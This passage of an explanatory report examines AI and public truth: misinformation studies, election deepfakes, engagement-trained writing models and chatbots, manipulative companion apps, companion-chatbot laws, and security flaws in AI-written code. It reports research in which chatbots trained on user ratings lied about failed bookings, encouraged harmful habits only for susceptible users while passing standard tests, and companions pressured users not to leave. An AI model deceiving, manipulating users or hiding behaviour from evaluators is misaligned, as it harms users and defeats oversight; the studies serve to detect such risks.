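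Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines, but few people saw them. Flagged links received 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent. *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, says flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged links lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points, 46 times as much. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, which reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination, received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

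MIT Sloan reports that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without vaccine-skeptical content online. That figure is extrapolated from what people said they intended to do just after reading a headline, not from observed behaviour. Even if the true number is much smaller, the study is evidence that online content can affect behaviour on a large scale, and that outright falsehoods contributed very little of the effect. A series of accurate reports about rare deaths can leave readers with a false idea of the risk, much as a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user by choosing which true headlines to pass on. Fact-checkers who rate one claim at a time would not catch either problem.

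### AI fakes in elections

Many people expected AI to make false content much more harmful in 2024, when countries with over half the world's population held elections. According to the Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the most severe global threat over the following two years, ahead of war and extreme weather. Van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky (2024) wrote that February that the warnings were dire, but that some scholars doubted whether disinformation could sway an election.

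Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases in a collection by the magazine *WIRED* involved no intent to deceive; some were satire or openly labelled campaign material. For most of the rest, they judged that someone could have made equally misleading content cheaply without AI. Social media users had already viewed a deceptively edited video of Biden more than 17 million times in 2020, according to a press report that Budak and colleagues cite.

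Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. The figure is the company's own and omits whatever the fact-checkers missed, including anything that circulated in private messages, but it counts against the prediction that AI would produce large amounts of misinformation.

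A study that finds no effect may still have missed a small one. A survey of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would miss a one-point shift that could decide a close election. That uncertainty may help explain why the UN panel's report contains conflicting passages on elections.

The tools have improved since. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denied it and won with more than 60 per cent of the vote. The fake was more convincing than most from 2024, but Connolly and the real broadcaster could refute its claim within hours. A false claim about something less public, such as a private conversation, would be harder to refute in time.

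A count of fakes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, whether high or low, would not show how much harm they did. Researchers would need to know how many voters saw each fake, how many believed it before and after a correction, and whether voters who saw it then behaved differently from similar voters who had not.

### Does demand limit misinformation?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI would prove exaggerated. They argued that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Someone who reads ten conspiracy articles a day already has thousands to choose from, and would still read about ten if AI produced a million more. People with no interest in such articles would still ignore them. Better-looking fakes would add little, since crude ones already satisfy those who want to believe them.

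Budak and colleagues report that when the far-right social network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, total consumption of fringe content did not detectably fall, because users moved to similar sites. On YouTube, only 0.4 per cent of algorithmic recommendations led to extremist channels. This is good evidence that users' demand for such content matters, but the later experiment on X, in which switching on the ranked feed changed users' opinions, suggests that what a platform supplies can matter too.

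The vaccine study shows a limit to the argument. More than 50 million people saw the misleading headline about the doctor, and most presumably wanted news rather than reasons to avoid a vaccine.

Chatbots could weaken the argument further, because people consult them about almost everything. A resident of Alder who would never visit a conspiracy website may ask a chatbot how long to boil her water. If it wrongly tells her that boiling removes arsenic, she has been exposed to misinformation even though she was looking for accurate advice.

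A chatbot can also meet demand too small to be worth a publisher's effort. Few people would read an article claiming that one particular man's neighbours are spying on him, but a chatbot can write it for him in seconds. If it also agrees with him over many conversations, it may increase his appetite for such material, a change that the argument about demand doesn't account for. The exchange is private, so no fact-checker will see it. A chatbot can also respond to his particular doubts, which an article can't, although the same ability makes it useful for correcting false beliefs.

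If a chatbot's answers are more accurate than what people would otherwise have read, these same features will spread accurate information to people who never looked for it. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument was mainly about content that people publish, and it has held up fairly well for that content. For chatbots, the harm depends more on how often the answers are wrong and whether users can tell.

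### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can damage shared truth even if nobody believes them, because they make real evidence easier to deny. The UN panel calls the benefit to liars the "liar's dividend". Donald Trump tried to take advantage of it in August 2024, when he claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real, and many photographers and members of the public had recorded it.

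Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely denying real scandals in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians, then read an invented response from the politician. Some responses suggested that nobody could know what was true any more, and others accused the politician's opponents of a smear. When participants had read about the scandal in a text report, both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. When participants saw video of the scandal, the denials mostly failed. The denials did not lower general trust in the media in either case.

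Denials may have failed against video because it was still hard to fake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a politician took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20 per cent chance that a real video of it will surface. While fakes are difficult to make, the chance that someone will produce one is only 0.1 per cent, whether or not he is guilty. A video should then raise the viewer's belief in his guilt to 98 per cent. If the chance of a fake rises to 5 per cent, the same video should raise it to only about 55 per cent. Her greater doubt is reasonable because a recording is weaker evidence when it is easier to fake. The experiments took place before convincing video generators became widely available, so their reassuring result for video may not last.

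People who overestimate how common fakes are will discount real evidence too much. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, far above any of the measured figures. They suggest that exaggerating the problem could itself reduce public trust. Warnings about deepfakes carry the same risk if they teach people to doubt everything equally.

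Independent recordings reduce the dividend. In the bribe example, a second video from an unconnected source would raise the viewer's belief from 55 to about 85 per cent, even where fakes are easy to make.

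## Training AI systems to win attention

People wrote most of the false and angry posts in these studies, and the platforms' AI only chose who would see them. A language model can also write the posts, and a company can train it on clicks or likes much as it trains a chatbot on raters' choices. Three uses of AI to win attention are easy to confuse:

- A *feed* selects from what exists. In Birch, it sorts the posts that residents have written about their water and shows each reader those she is most likely to react to.
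- An *engagement-trained writer* produces the posts. A campaign asks it for fifty versions of a post about the water and publishes whichever draws the most clicks.
- An *engagement-trained chatbot* holds one person's attention in a private conversation. It has no public audience, only a user who might close the app.

### What changes when AI writes the posts

A feed can only show what somebody has posted. If Birch's residents write three calm posts about the water on a quiet day, even a feed that ranks posts only by replies has nothing angrier to show on that subject. A writing model removes this limit. Suppose posts' ability to attract replies follows a bell curve. The best of three posts is on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Few towns produce 10,000 posts about one event, but a model can write that many drafts.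 Training the model on its best drafts then shifts the whole curve, so even its ordinary drafts attract more replies.

The limit was never strict, because people also learn to write what a feed rewards. But this takes them time, and many have a reputation to protect or would rather not lie about their neighbours.

Companies already use such systems for advertisements and notifications. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and target audience, so Meta knew which text in each pair had drawn more clicks. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained a language model to score well on it. In a ten-week test in early 2024 with nearly 35,000 American advertisers, those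 given the click-trained model got a click rate 6.7 per cent higher than those given a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The advertisers could edit or reject any suggestion. The main results cover clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, not the accuracy of the advertisements.

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, have considered the risk to accuracy. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, which writes phone notifications for hundreds of millions of users a day. Human writers can produce only a few thousand notifications daily, while users upload hundreds of millions of videos or more. A language model drafts several notifications for a video in styles such as suspense or emotion, and a reward model picks the draft likely to get the most clicks. The click rate was 14 per cent higher than for the machine-written notifications they replaced.

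The engineers also explored training the writer on the click reward, but have held back for now. Users are much more likely to click on a notification that mentions a celebrity or a specific number, so a writer trained on clicks could learn to include these whether or not they appear in the video. Bie and colleagues call the resulting fabrication unacceptable, though they do not report how often it occurred. Picking the most clickable draft carries a milder form of this risk, because a draft may already contain an invented number.

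### El and Zou's experiment

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on an audience's choices makes a model less truthful. They used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The social media task worked like this:

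1. The model reads a news article and writes two posts, each preceded by some reasoning that the audience does not see. Its instructions are to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.
2. Twenty simulated readers compare the posts. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, with a different persona for each. Every reader writes down some thoughts and chooses one post to like.
3. The researchers train the model on these reactions, using 1,024 articles, and test it on 1,024 others.

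They compared two ways of training. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the losing post and makes the winner more probable. It minimises the loss

L_RFT = −E[log π(m_y | a)],

where a is the article, m_y is the post that most readers preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and π is the probability the model gives to that text. E is the average over the training examples. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what the readers thought:

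L_TFB = L_RFT − λ × E[Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)].

Here t_i is reader i's written reaction, m_1 and m_2 are the two posts, and the sum covers all 20 readers. The weight on the reactions, λ, was 1. A reader may write that one post felt vague and the other vivid, which gives the model more information than the choice alone.

GPT-4o then checked the test posts for harmful content. The table shows its results for what the researchers call disinformation.

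| Model | Training | Contests won against the untrained version (per cent) | Posts flagged as disinformation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66 |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4 | 3.97 |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5 | 4.79 |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78 |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8 | 6.64 |
| Llama | Text feedback | 52.4 | 5.53 |

The paper's best-known result, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Out of 1,024 posts, that is about 17 flagged posts before training and about 49 after, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to about 57, even though its posts also became more popular. After training, Llama still produced more flagged posts than Qwen.

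"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a post contained any number or quantitative claim absent from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the toll as 80. The check catches errors like this, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false accusation without a number.

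### How far the result reaches

Across all three tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, though many of the increases were small. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches by 57 per cent, but this was a rise from about 9 pitches to about 15 out of 1,024, which could be chance. Qwen won barely more than half of its sales contests after this training, so it became no more persuasive. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen posts, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's taste and how much from the extra training.

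El and Zou's abstract, which also appears in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from two different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent increase in election disinformation.

The results also depended on the audience. The personas in the main experiment came from a collection that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When the researchers replaced them with simple demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city, populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average. On social media, flagged posts increased for Qwen under text feedback but fell in the other three cases.

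Only the sales task was tested on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches that Llama wrote before and after text feedback, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. This shows that a model trained on simulated customers can also become more persuasive to real ones. But the participants did not see the original product description, so they could not tell whether a feature was invented. Nobody tested whether real readers prefer the posts with made-up numbers.

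The experiment therefore shows that training on an audience's approval can, but does not always, make a model less faithful to its sources, even when it is instructed to stick to the facts. It provides no estimate for any deployed system. The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, for two of the tasks, but report only how often it won, not how often it fabricated. OpenAI refused to run the training job for the election task. A convincing replication would use current models and real readers, and check whether claims were false rather than whether they contained new numbers. Until then, the Kuaishou engineers' observation that numbers attract real clicks is some of the best support for the mechanism.

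### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot can adapt to each person, while a writing model has to please an audience on average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. OpenAI later used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. The researchers' main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. After each batch of conversations, they adjusted it towards replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down.

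They set up four situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating, and the chatbot learned to give the bad reply in all of them:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
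- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The last of these would contribute most directly to fragmentation, because a chatbot that agrees with both camps in Birch gives each camp more reason to think the other is lying.

Because it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards such replies, the researchers repeated the drug-habit setting with only a small minority who did. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. In an appendix, the researchers report that it learned the same behaviour when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

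Such a chatbot is hard to catch. If it misleads nine in ten of the susceptible users, fewer than 2 per cent of all its conversations will look wrong. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

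The behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed the four settings so that bad replies would be rewarded. They acknowledge that one of the settings was unrealistic. The study shows what this kind of training can teach a model if some users reward bad replies, but not how many real users would do so.

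### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Some evidence comes from companion apps already in use, which offer an artificial friend or partner to talk to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used emotional pressure. In these replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon, pleaded loneliness, or role-played holding the user back by the arm, among other tactics.

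| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies to a goodbye (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0 |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0 |
| Replika | No | 31.0 |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5 |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5 |
| Flourish | No | 0.0 |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave.

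The audit cannot show why the other apps behave as they do. Their makers may have trained them to prolong conversations, but a model could also pick up clinginess from fiction in its training data or from a user's description of a needy character.

In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other manipulative replies had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger explained the extra activity, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

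Training AI systems to win attention can harm shared truth indirectly. The severe delusions in the transcript study developed over thousands of messages, and an app that is harder to stop using gives such delusions more time to develop. It also leaves users less time with friends who might question what the chatbot says.

### Do the companies have a reason to do this?

The argument about outrage starts from the premise that companies that profit from attention will train their systems to maximise it. How well this describes a chatbot company depends on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to keep customers from cancelling, but each additional message uses computing power without adding revenue. Business customers who pay for each use mainly want the work done correctly.

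The table of companion apps only weakly supports this. The two apps with the highest rates carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Subscriptions and in-app purchases also reward companies for making users strongly attached to an app.

The largest chatbot companies have taken different approaches to advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent in the app. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay free of advertising, partly because advertising creates an incentive to optimise for engagement. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant since December 2025 to personalise the posts and advertisements they see.

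A company that promises not to maximise time spent can still set other usage targets. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had set its staff a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal by making its product more useful or more flattering, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it has done.

Some platforms now both generate videos with AI and choose which ones users see. Meta launched a feed of AI-generated videos called Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI launched its Sora app a few days later. OpenAI said it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent and would limit endless scrolling for teenagers by default. It announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. In both feeds, people typed the requests and the platform ranked the resulting videos, so human ideas still limited the supply. That limit would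 disappear if a company used viewing time to train the video generator and let it choose its own subjects. Meta already uses clicks to train the model that writes text in its advertising tool.

### Whether customers would punish it

Inaccuracy also costs companies money, which gives them a reason to limit it. A law firm will drop a chatbot that invents cases. An advertiser that publishes a false claim risks prosecution under consumer law, so it has reason to read what the tool suggests. Bie and colleagues note that poor notifications lead people to turn notifications off or delete the app, and Kuaishou gave up some clicks for accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot.

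Customers can punish inaccuracy only if they find out about it. Someone who taps on a notification about a celebrity sees within seconds whether the celebrity is in the video. Someone who reads that 80 people died in Quetta will probably never learn that the source said at least 78. And a reader who enjoys a false story about her political opponents suffers little of the harm, which falls mostly on them and on the town's ability to settle disagreements.

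De Freitas and colleagues tested this by asking 1,137 people to read a single exchange and say how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 when it role-played grabbing the user. It was 43 when the chatbot promised one more thing to say, which was the most effective tactic. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that a company could lose customers if its manipulation is crude and keep them if it is subtle. Average satisfaction would also hide the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues produced, because 98 per cent of users got good advice.

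Competition therefore probably protects accuracy fairly well in paid professional work, where customers check the results. It offers less protection in entertainment, companionship and political content.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

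California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Every three hours, they must by default remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted reward features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction.

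These rules deal mainly with self-harm and with mistaking a machine for a person, so they would do little about the farewell tactics. Participants in the experiments knew they were talking to an AI. The promise of one more thing to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, long before a three-hour reminder would appear.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Delaying a user's goodbye once would hardly qualify, so a regulator would have to show what months of such conversations had done to someone. None of these laws requires a company to publish the measures it uses to train its chatbot. But in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission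 ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots.

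## Security weaknesses in code written by AI

The argument about insecure software relies on the claim that AI writes vulnerable code and that reviewers miss the flaws. Estimates of how often AI's code is flawed range from about one file in eight to nine answers in ten, mostly because researchers counted different things. The few studies that compare AI's code with people's are less alarming, but AI also increases the amount of code people have to check.

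### How a model comes to write insecure code

A language model learns to program from public code, which includes careless and outdated programs. If most of the examples skip a safety check, the model will tend to skip it too. Developers train and grade coding models largely on whether their programs run and pass tests, and an insecure program can pass any test that doesn't cover the weakness. The model may also lack information about the system its code will join. For example, a setting that shows detailed error messages is useful on a programmer's own machine but dangerous on a public website, and a user who writes a short request may not mention which one the code is for.

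Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, give a textbook example. They asked seven models for a web page that shows an image when a visitor supplies its name. Gemini's answer, slightly simplified, added the name to the folder's address and sent back whatever file was there:

`send_file("images/" + name)`

This works for a name like "well.jpg". But a name can also contain symbols that mean "go up one folder", so a visitor could obtain a private file stored elsewhere on the machine. Programmers call this flaw *path traversal*. IBM's watsonx avoided it by using a function that refuses to leave the folder:

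`send_from_directory("images", name)`

Both versions display the image, so someone who only tried the page with ordinary names would not notice a difference.

### What a flaw rate measures

A *flaw rate per test task* is the share of a researcher's test tasks where the model's answer contains a flaw. Researchers usually choose tasks that are easy to get wrong, so this rate is likely higher than the rate in everyday work.

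A *flaw rate per file* is the share of files in a collection of real code that contain a flaw. Researchers usually detect the flaws with a scanner, a program that searches code for known bad patterns. Scanners miss some flaws and flag some code that has no flaw.

An *exploited vulnerability* is a flaw that somebody has used to attack running software. The flawed code must be in use, an attacker must be able to reach it, and other defences must fail to stop the attack. Most research on AI-written code counts flaws rather than attacks. Kahn and Hastings (2026) note in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* that reports attributing a company's security breach to such code are still limited. Such breaches may be rare, or investigators may seldom know who or what wrote the code.

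### Laboratory tests

The best-known figure comes from a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues, which found that about 40 per cent of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote were vulnerable. They tested only an early version of Copilot, on tasks built around common weaknesses, and did not compare it with human programmers. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers later turned the study's tasks into a standard test.

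Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 of these tasks to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old. Depending on the model, 73 to 90 per cent of answers contained at least one flaw. These figures are higher than Pearce and colleagues' partly because the researchers searched every answer for 12 kinds of flaw, not only the one the task was meant to provoke. They used GPT-4o to detect six of the 12 kinds, so a model's judgement affected the detection of 436 of the 995 flaws. They had no human-written code to compare with the models' answers.

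Newer models still make many of these mistakes. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave 26 of the tasks to four Claude models and checked their first drafts with two scanners. The scanners flagged nothing in 54 per cent of drafts from Opus 4.8, the best model, and 31 per cent of those from Haiku 4.5, the worst. The more recent Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model isn't always safer. These results can't be compared directly with those for the older models because the scanners and tasks were different, and Surikov didn't test people either.

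Programs usually go through many rounds of changes. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) studied what happens when AI makes all of them. They started with ten programs that scanners and experts had found secure. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. Versions from the first round had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities each, compared with 6.2 for versions from the last three rounds.

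The number of vulnerabilities depended heavily on the instructions. Requests for new features led to 158, while requests for better security led to 38. In one example, GPT-4o removed a check on memory limits to make a program faster. Even when the researchers asked for better security, it sometimes replaced a standard encryption tool with a faulty one of its own.

The programs started with no known flaws, so they could only get worse, but this doesn't explain why they kept getting worse. Longer and more complicated versions had more vulnerabilities, as is also common in code written by people. The researchers didn't compare the AI with people making the same changes, and they deliberately let nobody review the code between rounds. The experiment is therefore a warning about unsupervised revision, and it has become more relevant as AI agents work for longer on their own.

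*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that tests like these typically have no matched human baseline. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, describe an attempt to provide one. Copilot repeated people's mistakes about 33 per cent of the time, but every task came from code in which a person had already introduced a vulnerability, so the human failure rate was 100 per cent by design.

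### Code in public use

Flaw rates are much lower in code that people have chosen to publish. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 files, found on the code-sharing website GitHub in February 2024, whose comments credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. A scan found no recognised weakness in 87.9 per cent of the files and an average of between four and five per file in the rest. Weaknesses appeared in 16 to 18.5 per cent of Python files, depending on the AI tool, and in about 9 per cent of JavaScript files. The researchers did not scan human-written files, so these figures can't show whether AI made the code less secure. The figures also exclude code from people who used AI without mentioning it.

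Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector to try to identify AI-written code even when developers had not acknowledged it. They applied it to changes made since 2022 in GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly reported vulnerabilities. Flaws in code the detector labelled as AI-written were about as severe as those in code it labelled as human-written, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could reach 86.8 per cent of the flaws in the AI-labelled code over a network, compared with 80.8 per cent of those in the human-labelled code.

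The detector is too inaccurate to support much of this. In a test on equal numbers of human and AI files, it caught 72 per cent of the AI files, and 72 per cent of its AI labels were correct, which implies that it also mislabelled about 29 per cent of the human files. In the real projects, it attributed between 25 and 45 per cent of files to AI, depending on the programming language. At the same error rate, it could have produced the lower figure even if people had written every file. The study also puts AI's contribution at 60 to 68 per cent throughout 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Its human examples came from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly be detecting modern code rather than AI code. Mislabelling would also hide real differences between human and AI flaws, so their similar severity is weak evidence that they are equally dangerous.

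*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison. The researchers used comments to identify AI-written code, then matched each piece with human code of similar length and in the same language, written for the same project before its first known use of AI. A scanner raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. Many of these alerts concerned harmless untidiness, such as code that never runs. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost the same, at 0.51 per thousand lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

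These averages combine languages with different results. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. The sample also depends on programmers who openly credit AI, who may be more careful than others.

Mao and colleagues suggest that AI code looks better in real use than in laboratory tests because programmers choose, correct and adapt what the model gives them. The tasks also differ, since most everyday code doesn't involve passwords or private files. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make a laboratory flaw rate a poor guide to published software. But if human correction keeps the rates equal, they may diverge when people check less.

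### The same mistake in many programs

Even if AI models and human programmers produce serious flaws at the same rate, AI-written code could make a widespread failure much more likely, because many programs could share the same flaw. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each write their own website, and 100 of the sites have a serious flaw. An attacker has to discover each flaw separately if they are all different, but if one model produced the same flaw in all 100 sites, an attacker who discovers it once can use it against all of them.

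Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, had six models generate 1,050 programs, most of them for websites such as shops and blogs. The same weaknesses tended to recur in a model's code when the researchers reworded a request or asked for a different kind of website, so the researchers could often predict at least one of a program's weaknesses without reading its code. A scanner flagged these weaknesses, and the researchers did not confirm that each one was exploitable.

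One repeated mistake can account for a large share of the flaws in a model's code. About a quarter of the flaws that Morkonda and colleagues found came from leaving a website's debug mode switched on, which can reveal private information and let a stranger run commands. Amazon's CodeWhisperer was the only one of the seven models that never did this. A company can therefore probably remove some common flaws from all its model's future code by correcting one such mistake.

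The evidence that different models share the same flaws is weaker. Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for three office scripts each, and found that nine of 17 kinds of vulnerability appeared in code from all three models. They concluded that the task matters more than the model. But they had an AI tool review the code and told it to list no more than five problems per script. It listed five for all nine scripts, so the similar totals across models may only reflect that limit.

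People also repeat each other's mistakes, because they copy code from the same websites and build on the same shared components. Mao and colleagues found that the two most common kinds of alert were the same in human and AI code. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found a small set of recurring weaknesses in 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed, but recurrence alone doesn't show that AI code is more uniform than human code. Wang and colleagues claim that nearly identical insecure code appears in unrelated projects because of shared models, but report no count of such cases.

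Laboratory evidence therefore supports the premise well for the output of a single model, but nobody has shown that AI causes real, unrelated projects to share more exploitable flaws. If it does, those flaws could be harder to repair than flaws in a shared component. A component's maintainers can publish one corrected version for everyone to install, whereas code that a model wrote separately for 100 organisations has no common maintainer, and the organisations may not know that they share a flaw.

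### Reviewers, confidence and volume

Mousavi and colleagues tested whether programmers notice the weaknesses. They recruited 44 professionals and gave each two security tasks, one to do with Copilot and one without AI. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection. The harder one was to let a program read a user's unread email count with the user's permission. The researchers told all participants that their code would be assessed for security.

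| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs on the harder task, out of 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Average time on the harder task | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, either task | 0 | 0 |
| Times a participant recognised that their program was insecure, out of 44 | 8 | 3 |

Copilot doubled the number of working programs for the harder task, but none of them were fully secure. A program that doesn't work can't expose anyone's email, so AI can increase the amount of insecure software in use even if it doesn't make any program less secure. People were overconfident with or without Copilot, and the difference in the last row could be due to chance.

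Mousavi and colleagues also summarise three earlier user studies, whose results conflict. In one, 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with AI and were more likely to overestimate its security. In another, with 58 students, AI increased critical flaws by at most 10 per cent. A third, with 25 participants, found that AI improved security only on the more complex problem. All three studies were small and used older models, so they can't settle whether AI makes programmers more overconfident.

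AI may also change when programmers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that their attention to security shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Years of experience did not reliably predict who did well. A reviewer has to notice what is missing from code that already looks finished, rather than decide what each line should do.

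That makes review more important just as there is more code to review. In an invented example, a team writes 1,000 lines a day containing ten flaws, and reviewers who read every line catch six and miss four. AI then triples the team's output without changing the flaw rate, so there are 30 flaws a day, but the reviewers still have time for only 1,000 lines. They catch six again, and 24 get through, six times as many as before. To bring that back to four, the AI code would need five sixths fewer flaws per line, or the team would need another way to catch them.

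There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined changes proposed by AI agents that attracted no discussion, and found that 98.5 per cent left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. A project that accepts thousands of such changes could still collect many flaws from the other 1.5 per cent. Mao and colleagues found that changes involving AI needed more follow-up work over the next 30 to 90 days than human ones, mostly because people kept having to revise a minority of them. Checks made only in the first week would miss much of this later work.

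### How far AI code has reached critical software

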